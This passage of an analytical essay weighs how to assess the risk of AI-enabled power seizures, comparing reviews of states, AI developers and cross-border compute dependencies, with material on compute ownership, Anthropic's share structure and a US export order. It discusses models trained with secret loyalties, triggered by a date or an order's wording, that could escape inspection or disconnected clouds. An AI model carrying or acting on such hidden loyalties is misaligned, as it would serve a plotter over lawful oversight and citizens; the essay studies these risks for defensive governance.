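Two reviews can't replace the statistics behind a coup forecast, which need far more cases. Any total score for the United States or China would depend on weights that somebody had simply chosen.

Reviewers could still compare the two states' answers to particular questions. If one person can retrain the military's models in one country and four people must agree in the other, the first arrangement is more dangerous, however much weight that question deserves. Reviewers could also compare each state with itself a year earlier, much as the LSE students compared Haiti with its own past. This may be more useful, since a president who removes a second approval from the army's AI systems has done something alarming even if the other country never required one.

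Unequal access is harder to overcome. A congressional committee could question American engineers under oath, while foreign reviewers of China would have to rely on published documents, procurement notices and defectors. They would find fewer problems in China because they could see less. They would then rank the more secretive state as safer, unless they marked every question they couldn't answer as a possible danger.

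## The case for assessing AI companies

Much of a review of the United States would cover Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so it may make more sense to assess the companies directly. Their staff train the models and have the best opportunity to plant a secret loyalty in one. A single developer can also supply several governments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies, reports that Anthropic's model answers questions for the British government's website and that the company has also worked for the Pentagon.

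Developers also have models that the public can't use. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser, and could write programs to exploit them without human guidance. Anthropic restricted access to it and released only a successor with more safeguards to the general public. The restriction was sensible, but it left the company's staff with an ability that very few other people had.

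Better security at a developer protects all its customers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that thirty governments use the same model, that *q* (the chance of a secret loyalty) is 2%, and that *e* (the chance that it would lead to a seizure) is 10% in each country. The expected number of seizures is 30 × 10% × 2%, or 0.06. If one government reduces its own *e* to zero, the total falls by 0.002. If the developer halves *q*, the total falls by 0.03, fifteen times as much. The seizures would also be clustered. Most likely there is no secret loyalty and so no seizures, but if there is one, it would lead to about three seizures on average.

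A company review can estimate *q* but not *e*, because a developer may know little about what its customers do. When interviewers pressed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about his company's system and its possible role in a deadly strike, he conceded that he did not know how the American military had used the system. The review would therefore leave out how much power each government had given the model.

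### How a lead of months could become power over a state

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) starts from the premise that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already use it to find and repair flaws before attackers can exploit them. Auditors may need it to detect AI-run fraud, and eventually every army would depend on it for protection against other armies' AI.

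This dependence is less dangerous while several companies sell equally good systems, because a government can use one company's AI to check another's. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. Cotra worries about what will happen to a gap of that size once AI greatly speeds up AI research.

A lead in capability is roughly the lead in time multiplied by the speed of progress. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its rivals. If research becomes ten times faster and the company stays three months ahead, its lead is worth thirty months of progress at today's speed. Its AI may then be so much better that no other system can defend against it, and the state would have to rely on the company's AI for protection from that same AI.

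Cotra describes two ways the company could use this position. It could sell the police and the army AI that it had secretly trained to obey the chief executive instead of the normal chain of command. Or it could sell nothing and use a huge AI workforce to develop weapons that might threaten even the American military.

The argument depends on the lead lasting. Rivals could shorten it by hiring the leader's engineers, stealing its model or learning from its published research, and a shortage of chips might keep research from speeding up as much as the argument assumes. Cotra accepts that the outcome depends on how fast AI improves, though she thinks there is a good chance a lead of a few months would be enough. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's chief executive told his staff one company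 could come to dominate all its rivals. He called that outcome terrible, but also said that OpenAI could not risk losing ground to competitors.

One possible solution is to keep several companies at the same level. Cotra points out that this would be hard to arrange, and that a closer race would leave each company less time to make its AI safe. She prefers two other remedies:

1. Any model that a company uses internally must also be for sale to anyone.
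2. Companies must train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive or anybody else to secretly train them otherwise.

Requiring companies to sell every internal model would reduce exclusive access, but it would also give buyers Mythos's ability to attack computers, which is why Mythos was restricted. A compromise would be to give new models immediately to government testers and a few competing companies, and sell them to the public later. Even then, the developer might be able to run far more copies than any customer could afford.

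The second remedy, which deals with secret loyalties, seems the better of the two, but it would do less against a self-coup in which the leader's orders are legal, as Davidson thinks they might be under current American law. Both remedies require someone outside the company to check compliance, as Cotra says. Judging by the remedies, that person should measure figures such as the number of months between a model's first internal use and its sale, and the number of people who must approve a change to its training.

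### Who owns the compute, and who uses it

A huge AI workforce needs chips to run on, and some frontier developers own very few. Stead and Hobbs write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. Their most likely source is a newsletter in which Epoch AI attributed about that share to five companies, these three plus Meta and Oracle. In a separate data note, Epoch AI puts the five companies' share at 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

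The share for three companies is smaller. Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), which reports on the same data, gives Microsoft just under 3.5 million and Amazon about 2.5 million. The three companies together own about 11 million out of 20 million, or 55%. Stead and Hobbs may have had a different market in mind. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that these three companies control two-thirds of cloud computing, but that figure includes ordinary computing as well as AI.

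Ownership also differs from use, so the table adds estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) of how much compute developers used for research, training and running their models. All figures are for the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Company | AI compute owned | AI compute used by its frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 | 1.6 (Google DeepMind) |
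| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 | No estimate |
| Amazon | 2.5 | No estimate |
| OpenAI | Very little | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | Very little | 1.2 |

Meta's main AI laboratory used about 1 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI about 0.6 million. The five developers together therefore used about 30% of the world's AI compute. The estimate for Google DeepMind is especially uncertain, ranging from 1 million to 2.5 million, so OpenAI may not have used more.

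These figures make Google a special case. A plotter at OpenAI would have to run a secret AI workforce mostly on machines belonging to Microsoft, Oracle or the cloud company CoreWeave, any of which could close the account if it found out. A plotter at the top of Google could use Google's own machines. Google DeepMind uses only about a third of Google's AI compute, so the plotter could also take chips from other parts of the business, although customers who rent them would notice. A company review should therefore record who else could switch off a developer's machines. This can be another developer, since Google rents compute to Anthropic, and SpaceX rents some to both of them.

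By the same count, Chinese companies together own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, less than any one of the largest American owners. The count excludes smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. So no Chinese company could run an AI workforce anywhere near as large as Google's without a great deal of outside help.

### Existing measures of companies

Researchers have proposed one index that would measure power directly. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, reject a single score for how powerful a company is, because power is a relation between two parties. They would describe the power of one party, A, over another, B, along several dimensions:

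- The bases are the resources that A could use, such as compute, money or expertise.
- The means are the ways in which A can use those resources to influence B.
- The scope is the set of B's actions that A can affect.
- The degree is how much A can change the probability that B takes a particular action.
- The costs are what it costs A to exert influence and B to respond to it.

If A is an AI company and B is a defence ministry, the bases would include the company's model, and the means might be a threat to withdraw it. The scope might include the ministry's decision to sign a contract on the company's terms. If the probability of the ministry signing were 20% without the threat and 70% with it, the degree for that action would be 50 percentage points.

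The index is still a concept and has no scores. Kim and colleagues want experts to choose its indicators through repeated rounds of surveys and interviews, until their answers stop changing. Kim and colleagues start with four groups of actors: academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments. The technology sector group is far too broad for assessing power seizures because it puts Google together with a small start-up, though the design would allow separate entries for large companies.

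A more serious difficulty for this purpose is that the index covers power that somebody exercises over somebody else and leaves out unused capacities. A secret loyalty may have no effect for years and then determine who controls an army. An assessor who adopted the index would have to add such dormant power. The assessor might be able to record some of it under the bases, such as a developer's access to the training of a military model, even if the developer had never abused that access.

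The Future of Life Institute grades individual AI companies. In its July 2026 assessment, seven experts rated nine companies on 37 indicators, covering areas such as testing for dangerous abilities, current harms and company governance. On a scale that runs up to 4.3, Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta scored 1.32, and the other five scored below 1.

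None of the 37 indicators concerns power seizure. The report mentions concentration of power only in a list of harms that its benchmarks do not capture. A model with a secret loyalty could do well on those benchmarks, because they test how it behaves in ordinary use. The index also cannot measure how much a company invests in protecting its models from intruders, since companies rarely disclose this.

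Some of the evidence behind the grades is still relevant. OpenAI's leaders can override the company's safety advisory group. It is unclear whether any internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a model's deployment without the executives' agreement. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using its models widely for some time before outsiders finished testing them. No other company disclosed that much, so OpenAI's practice may not be the worst.

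Whistleblowing matters too, because an engineer ordered to plant a secret loyalty in a model needs someone to tell. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. An assessment of seizure risk could reuse these findings, but it would have to give them much more weight. A company's position might then change a great deal. Google's ownership of its compute, for example, doesn't affect its present grade.

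### Laws that regulate the developer

Legislators have already made the developer the unit of regulation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses similar thresholds and takes effect in January 2027. The Future of Life Institute also lists Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws in force or forthcoming.

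The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold and no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2025, the company that provides such a model has had to assess and reduce the risk, even if it is a foreign company selling in Europe.

Thresholds like these are a more stable basis for choosing what to assess than the gap between Chinese and American models, which can change within weeks. But they could miss a company that trains a very powerful model while earning little revenue. Such a company would avoid California's heaviest duties until the year after its revenue passed the limit, and someone plotting to seize power who kept the best model for private use might not want any revenue from it.

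None of these laws names power seizure as a risk. California's law covers disasters that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause over a billion dollars of damage, so it might not cover a bloodless coup. The European definition of systemic risk could, because it includes serious effects on public security and fundamental rights. California's law also requires large developers to send summaries to the state of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The legislature could add power seizure to those summaries without creating a new system.

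### What Anthropic's filing shows

A company that sells shares to the public has to explain who controls it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic did so in October 2026, in a filing that creates five classes of shares, only one of them for sale. A reviewer can use the filing to work out who could stop a chief executive from seizing power.

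Seven people, including Amodei, will control 50.1% of Anthropic's votes through Founder LLC (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Founder LLC holds the single share that carries those votes. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic still considers Mann a co-founder but has left him out of the group.

The 50.1% applies to general shareholder matters, while a separate trust elects most of the board, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The trustees of this Long-Term Benefit Trust may not directly own Anthropic shares. The founders lose their special vote if Founder LLC has fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days. Lichtenberg reports that the trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

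The trust is therefore a limited check on the founders. In June, Fortune (2026) described a "kill switch" that a large enough majority of investors could use against the arrangement. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run the company only after enough founders have left.

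Anthropic's governance is reassuring in some respects. A billionaire or a foreign government can't take over the company by buying its shares on the stock market. The board could dismiss a chief executive whom it caught plotting, and the founders do not choose most of its members. Control by seven people is also safer than control by one, as at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes. But the rules allow four of the seven to leave without ending the founders' control, which would then rest with three people. A reviewer would also need to know how the members of Founder LLC decide how to vote, because if one of them could direct the whole 50.1%, having several members would offer little protection.

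The filing is much less useful for finding a secret loyalty, since nobody needs a shareholder vote to plant one. An engineer who, acting alone, can change training data may be more dangerous than a founder without access to it. The board also can't dismiss someone for a plot it knows nothing about. To estimate *q*, a reviewer would need the company's training records and test results. Investors have no particular reason to ask for these, and a company can sell shares without revealing them.

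### Whether outsiders can inspect a company

Few companies let outsiders check such things. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public information and has to assume that companies' official reports are true. Its experts found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of their outside testers, which might make the testers less willing to criticise them. Four of the nine companies did not return the institute's questionnaire. A company could therefore rank higher because of good publicity, or lower because it disclosed problems that its competitors hide.

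This is a serious objection to scoring companies from public data, but a weaker one to choosing them as the unit of assessment. Armies and presidential offices keep secrets too, and are harder to inspect. A government can require a company to open its records as a condition of doing business, much as bank supervisors do. There are also few enough companies that a dozen teams could inspect every one in the institute's index and the most important developers missing from it, such as Moonshot.

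Some companies may accept inspectors voluntarily. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to let outside evaluators work inside the company, though he thinks it won't act on its other proposals for slowing AI development unless the whole industry does. Evaluators who were there every day could see how staff used an unreleased model, while testers who receive only the finished product can't. Altman reportedly favours an international body, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, that would audit models before release and check all frontier developers. Thirty governments that buy from the same company could then share one inspection instead of each requesting its own.

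Until that happens, assessors could count any question a company leaves unanswered as a possible danger, as they would in a review of China. This would give companies a reason to cooperate, at least if governments considered the results when buying AI. A small country could do little on its own, because a developer might rather lose the contract than answer.

Inspectors might still miss a well-hidden loyalty in a finished model. But they could check whether anyone could have planted one alone, which is easier if every change to the training leaves a record that its author can't delete.

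Even a perfect inspection of a developer would miss what happens to an open-weight model after its release. A ruler could download a model that Moonshot had trained honestly, retrain it to be loyal to the ruler, and run it on government computers. Moonshot could still receive an excellent score and have no way of knowing that its model had been retrained.

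## The case for tracing control across borders

A ruler who retrains a downloaded Moonshot model no longer needs Moonshot, but still needs chips, probably from an American company, and somewhere to run the model. A review of the developer misses this dependence, and a score for the ruler's country includes it as one factor at most. The fourth candidate for the unit of assessment is the dependence itself. An assessor using this unit would ask who depends on whom, for which layer of AI supply, and under whose law.

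One older source for this idea is the "territorial trap" that the geographer John Agnew described in 1994. He argued that scholars of international relations treated states as fixed blocks of territory, kept domestic and foreign affairs apart, and assumed that each society lived inside its own state's borders. Anyone who scores a country as if it had developed all its own AI makes much the same assumptions.

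In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how states gain power from links that cross borders, which they called "weaponized interdependence". Networks tend to grow around a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can spy on everyone who uses it or shut some of them out, as the Trump administration did to Iran through SWIFT, the messaging network for banks. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) applies the theory to cloud computing and adds the political scientist Lars Gjesvik's distinction between hubs that are places and hubs that are companies. The first fibre-optic undersea cables had many owners but came ashore at a few points, such as Miami and Porthcurno in Cornwall, which gave the American and British governments an advantage. Newer cables land in many more places but belong to a few technology companies,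 so the advantage has moved to those companies' home states.

### Where the compute is

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins made the first global map of AI compute in the public cloud. A cloud region is a group of connected data centres in one area. Customers have to choose the region where their work will run, so cloud companies publish which chips each region offers. In October 2023, the researchers went through the websites of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent and found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered the chips used for AI.

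They then sorted countries by the best chip on offer:

- The "Compute North" consists of fifteen countries, besides the United States and China, with Nvidia's A100 or H100, which are powerful enough to train advanced models.
- The "Compute South" consists of thirteen countries with nothing better than the V100, a chip from 2017 that is good enough to run finished models.
- The "Compute Desert" is everywhere else.

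A government in the Compute North could demand an audit before anyone trains a model on its territory. One in the Compute South could at least decide which systems run there. A ministry in the Compute Desert has to run any cloud AI it uses in another country, where its own police can't enter the data center.

The census placed Taiwan in the Compute South, even though TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips there. China had more AI regions than the United States, 27 to 22, although the United States has about seven times as much compute. The census counted regions rather than chips, so a region with a few hundred processors had the same weight as one with tens of thousands. The researchers interviewed ten experts, including three from the cloud companies, but none could or would give them chip numbers. The census also left out the chips Google designs for itself.

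Even so, the method is still in use. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted it because the data are public and cheap to collect, according to the OECD's paper *The geography of AI compute*. The OECD now gathers the data automatically and in finer detail, but it still can't tell how many chips a location has.

### Who operates it and who supplies the chips

The researchers recognised that location was only one part of control. In a later paper, *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu examine how much AI compute is on each country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips.

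ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports on a study of nine cloud companies, three each from the United States, China and Europe, with about 70% of the world market. The study found 132 cloud regions with AI chips in 33 countries. They were fairly spread out by location, with 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. But American companies ran 87 of the 132, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder. Since only 26 of the regions are in the United States, American companies must run at least 61 of the 106 elsewhere.

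Countries can therefore do well on one question and badly on the next.

| Country | AI compute on its territory | Run by its own companies | Chips from its own suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly Nvidia |
| China | Yes | Yes | Partly, with many Nvidia chips |
| France | Yes | Partly, through OVHcloud | No |
| Brazil | Yes, alone in South America | No | No |

Brazil's second "no" applies only to the nine companies in the census, and smaller Brazilian firms may rent out some AI compute.

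The chip layer is the most concentrated. Metavert's *Sovereign AI Infrastructure* puts Nvidia's market share at 80–90% and says TSMC manufactures virtually all advanced AI chips, roughly in line with Stead and Hobbs's figures. TSMC would be much harder to do without than Nvidia, because it also manufactures the chips that Google and Amazon designed partly to depend less on Nvidia. If Hawkins and colleagues had added a fourth question, about whether a country makes its own chips, it would have been hard to answer yes even for the United States.

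Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* that almost no country could control every layer of the AI stack, and they advise governments to map their dependencies at each layer. The conclusion is hard to dispute, even though their think tank, Brookings, receives donations from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and TSMC, which would all lose business if countries tried to manage without them.

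### Two states with a claim on one data centre

International law gives a state several grounds for claiming authority. Under the territorial principle, it can regulate what happens inside its borders. Under the nationality principle, it can regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. So when an American company runs a data centre in Brazil, both Brazil and the United States can claim authority over it.

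Foreign companies often operate a country's data centres. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of total investment value, which the paper used as a rough proxy for computing capacity. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the American share by value was 56%. Chinese companies accounted for 5% of total value, probably an underestimate because China publishes so little, and companies from the host country accounted for only 11%.

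Another 36% of the value had no identified operator. American companies accounted for three quarters of the rest. Their real share is probably lower, since a local operator is easier to overlook than a company like Microsoft. The data also end in 2024, before many of the largest AI projects began.

The best-known law based on a company's nationality is the US CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018 after Microsoft had fought a warrant for emails stored in Ireland. If American providers receive a valid order, they must hand over data under their control, wherever it is stored. Tech Policy Press puts China's National Intelligence Law in the same category, because it obliges Chinese companies to help the country's intelligence services abroad as well as at home.

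The CLOUD Act lets American investigators obtain data, which could help someone planning to blackmail a foreign minister. It doesn't let them switch off a model or change what it does, which would require other powers, such as sanctions or export controls. Richardson and colleagues point out that control also depends on whether the state can enforce its legal claim and whether the company cooperates. An assessor should therefore record what each law allows a state to do, not just that it applies.

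A host state can also give up some of its legal authority over data centres on its territory. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law, which would let foreign law govern some data centres in the country. A foreign government could have a data centre for its exclusive use, rather like an embassy. A cloud company could also host customers' data under the law of a country approved by the Saudi government. A map based on location would show all these data centres as Saudi. Saudi soldiers could still enter them in a crisis, whatever the law said.

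### Stargate UAE, layer by layer

Stargate UAE is a planned one-gigawatt cluster of AI chips in Abu Dhabi, part of a campus that American and Emirati officials want to expand to five gigawatts. Gulf Today (2025) reported that President Trump had brokered the deal, although the US had earlier restricted exports of advanced chips to the UAE because of its ties to China. In the 2023 census, the UAE was in the Compute Desert, and none of its three cloud regions had AI chips.

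| Layer | Who controls it | State with the strongest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Land and electricity | Emirati authorities | UAE |
| Buildings | Khazna, a company in the G42 group | UAE |
| Daily operation | OpenAI and Oracle | United States |
| Chips | Nvidia as designer, TSMC as manufacturer | United States, through export licences, and Taiwan |
| Network equipment | Cisco | United States |
| Models | OpenAI | United States |
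| Use | American companies and Emirati customers | Both |

Converge Digest describes how the Stargate UAE partners divided the work, with SoftBank of Japan as a further backer. According to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*, G42 is paying for the data center's construction, and the man who controls G42, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. So the landlord and the host state are practically the same. The operators, the chip designer and the developer all answer to the American government, and OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* states that the partners worked out the agreement in close coordination with it.

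Two entries in the table are less certain than the rest: who will use the cluster and who will own the chips. UAE Preferred, a promotional site, describes the cluster as compute for American companies, while Converge Digest describes it as a national platform for Emirati energy and other industries. The American government approved chip exports to G42, which suggests that G42 will own at least some of the chips, even though OpenAI and Oracle will run them.

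The site is not yet running. In December 2025, the head of an Emirati state investment fund expected the first 200 megawatts to be ready in the third quarter of 2026 (The National, 2025). The builders finished the two buildings only in December 2026 (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*). They have now begun commissioning, the testing before normal use (Telecompaper, *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*).

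The later phases may look quite different. Six people told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising the five-gigawatt plan because of the Iran war, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). Stan (2026) writes in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that smaller, hardened sites would replace the single campus. Iran has already changed the project by threatening to bomb it, but the table leaves Iran out because it supplies nothing and has no legal claim.

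No single score would describe this site well. Counting the chips as Emirati would credit the UAE's rulers with capacity they can't use without two American companies, while counting them as American would credit an American president planning a self-coup with chips that are on Emirati soil. The American side also depends on the UAE, because the agreement includes Emirati investment in OpenAI's data centres in the United States.

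### Thirty countries with one supplier

Suppose that thirty countries each face a 0.5% chance this year that someone will seize power there through a compromised model. These figures are invented. If every country has its own supplier and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one seizure is 1 − 0.995³⁰, or about 14%. If all thirty use the same supplier, and a compromise there would lead to a seizure in every country, the chance of at least one seizure is only 0.5%, but it would happen in all thirty countries together. The table adds a case in which two suppliers have fifteen customers each.

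| Arrangement | Chance of at least one seizure | Countries that fall if any do | Expected number of seizures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty suppliers | 14% | Usually one | 0.15 |
| Two suppliers | 1% | Usually fifteen | 0.15 |
| One supplier | 0.5% | Thirty | 0.15 |

The expected number is always 30 × 0.5%, or 0.15. A country index would give each country a score of 0.5% in all three cases, so nobody could tell from the scores which case was real.

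The case with one supplier seems to have by far the worst consequences, and most people would probably agree, because a country that falls alone can hope for help from others.

When one country falls to a power seizure, its neighbours can impose sanctions on the new ruler and take in refugees. If thirty countries fall at once, many of those neighbours have fallen too. Cloud dependence also tends to follow trade and alliances. Lehdonvirta and colleagues found that countries that import more from the United States host more American cloud infrastructure, while those with a history of conflict with the United States host much less. The countries that fell together would therefore often be those that would otherwise have helped each other.

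In December 2021 a small, accidental fault at one Amazon data centre in Virginia stopped banking apps, warehouses and robot vacuum cleaners across the eastern United States, because they all relied on the same supplier.

Real cases would probably fall between the extremes, because some governments would resist even if their supplier had been compromised. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the shared model contains a secret loyalty and that, if it does, each country has an independent 10% chance of a seizure. Each country's risk is still 0.5%, and the expected number of seizures is still 0.15, but the chance of at least one is now 4.8%.

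Statisticians know this difficulty as Galton's problem. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in about 350 societies. Francis Galton asked how many of the societies were independent, since some might have copied a custom from their neighbours or inherited it from common ancestors. Ten societies that all copied one custom are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

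By a standard formula, *n* cases that all have the same correlation *ρ* with one another count as about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent cases for estimating an average rate. Thirty perfectly correlated countries count as one case. In the intermediate example, *ρ* is about 0.1 and the thirty countries count as about eight, so a year without a seizure in any of them would be much less reassuring than it looked.

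An analyst could keep the country index and correct for shared suppliers by grouping the countries that use them, as statisticians often do with related cases. But the analyst would first need to know which countries each supplier serves.

### Whether "sovereign" AI reduces dependence

Governments that worry about foreign suppliers can now buy "sovereign" AI, often from the same suppliers. Some insist on full operational control and even majority local ownership of their cloud services, according to CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, Stanford, 2026) examines what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell under this label. It finds that the products give customers more control over data and computing, but often change how customers depend on these companies rather than ending that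 dependence.

In the weakest of the three types of cloud product, the American company still runs everything but adds technical controls. Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud so that it can't read their stored data. Microsoft and Amazon have also promised to go to court to fight any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues read this promise as an admission that American law still applies to them.

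In the second type, a local company runs the cloud with American technology. The French defence company Thales owns most of S3NS, which uses Google's software. This arrangement protects data much better from American demands, though S3NS presumably still needs Google's updates. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud offers less legal protection because Amazon owns it, even though only EU residents operate it.

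The strongest type, used mostly by armies and intelligence services, is a cloud with no connection to the provider's global network. Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how complete even this separation is.

OpenAI offers countries local access to its models but doesn't let them inspect or modify the underlying systems. Nvidia promises countries ownership of their AI, and by June 2026 it had led or supported "AI factories" in 25 of them. But a customer that builds everything on Nvidia's chips and software would find it expensive to switch to a competitor.

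None of these products does much about a secret loyalty. A disconnected cloud would block a signal sent over the internet, but a loyalty triggered by a date or by the wording of an order would still work. Disconnection might also stop the developer from repairing the model after discovering the problem.

Greater sovereignty may increase the risk of a self-coup. A president with a disconnected cloud, local staff and an open-weight model no longer needs a foreign supplier that might refuse. Tanner and colleagues warn that sovereign systems can become tools of digital authoritarianism. Sovereign products protect the government's control over its AI, which helps citizens only if someone else can constrain the government.

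### What a map of dependencies leaves out

Much of the information is secret, including the number of chips in each region. Richardson and colleagues could not name an operator for 53% of their projects. Contracts between ministries and AI developers are often just as hard to obtain, and they contain the most important terms, such as who may suspend the service and on what grounds. Governments could require some of this information by law. Norway already requires data centre operators to register and give basic details of their capacity and work. Each government can also read its own contracts, so it could map its own dependencies even if a complete global map is impossible.

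The number of links is also a problem. A large government has thousands of software suppliers, most of which could never help anyone seize power. An assessor would do better to begin with the systems that give orders to soldiers and police, pay officials or carry the government's communications. For each supplier of those systems, the assessor could record whether it can read the data, alter the system or stop it, and how long the government would need to replace the supplier. A supplier that can secretly alter the army's systems deserves more attention than one that can only stop them, because the army would at least notice if they stopped.

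The harder objection is that a country's dependence on a foreign supplier shows that the supplier has leverage, but not whether it intends harm. Almost every country could be harmed by a supplier that has no wish to harm it, and a map of these dependencies would look the same under a friendly American president as under a hostile one. When V-Dem's score for American democracy fell, Brazil still depended on the same American companies, but it had more reason to ask who might give those companies orders.

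## Who can command or cut off AI in another country

Someone abroad who supplies a government with AI, or who can give orders to the supplier, may be able to cut off the service, see what officials do with the AI, or make the AI act against them. Only the last could directly give anyone control of the state. Losing its AI would put a government in difficulty, but it wouldn't make the country's courts and army obey whoever cut off the service.

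Scoring countries works well if the state hosting a data centre holds the powers to command or cut off the AI there, because the data centre and whoever controls it are then in the same country. If companies or their home states hold these powers, the host country's score leaves out whoever controls the data centre. Governments and companies have used some of these powers since 2025, which provides evidence about who holds them.

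### The American order against Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 to the public. It offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, only to selected organisations. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign staff, could use either model anywhere in the world. HSF Kramer (2026) puts the deadline at 90 minutes.

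The same day, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company was disabling Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *US export control on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check the nationality of so many users. The public regained access to Fable after 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

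The government did not publish the order. According to Just Security, the most likely basis is a 2018 export control law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department had often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but this was its first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. Anthropic said publicly that the government had overreacted to a minor way around Fable's safeguards, but it obeyed the order within hours.

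Foreign customers had no say in the order, and they lost the newest abilities but still had access to other AI. Anthropic's other models kept running. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the European Union could still use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and Techzine reported that some organisations kept an older version of Mythos.

An order to cut off a particular customer, such as a foreign ministry, would be easier to carry out. Anthropic had to shut out everyone because it could not tell which members of the public were foreign. A ministry has a contract and a named account, which a company could close without disturbing any other customer.

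### Choosing who gets a model

A supplier can also deny a model to most people while giving it to a few. In April 2026, Anthropic let about 50 organisations use an early version of Mythos, through Project Glasswing, to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners, in over 15 countries, in June. New partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

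Business Today (2026) repeats a Financial Times list of fourteen of the countries, of which eight are in Europe and none is in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East. The only public bodies it names among the new partners are NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The European case shows that such an offer may not last. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic offered the EU access after weeks of negotiations, and the EU lost it days later because of the export order. When the Commerce Department partly relented on 26 June, every organisation it allowed to use Mythos 5 was American.

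At first Anthropic chose its own partners after consulting the American government. By July the White House had begun to decide who could use the newest models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), although an official denied that it approved companies' releases. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, recounts that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without a formal order, and launched the model widely only once the administration agreed. The think tank is critical of the administration, but OpenAI itself announced that it was acting on a government request. The rules for future models remain secret, and it is unknown whether they prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions*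 (2026).

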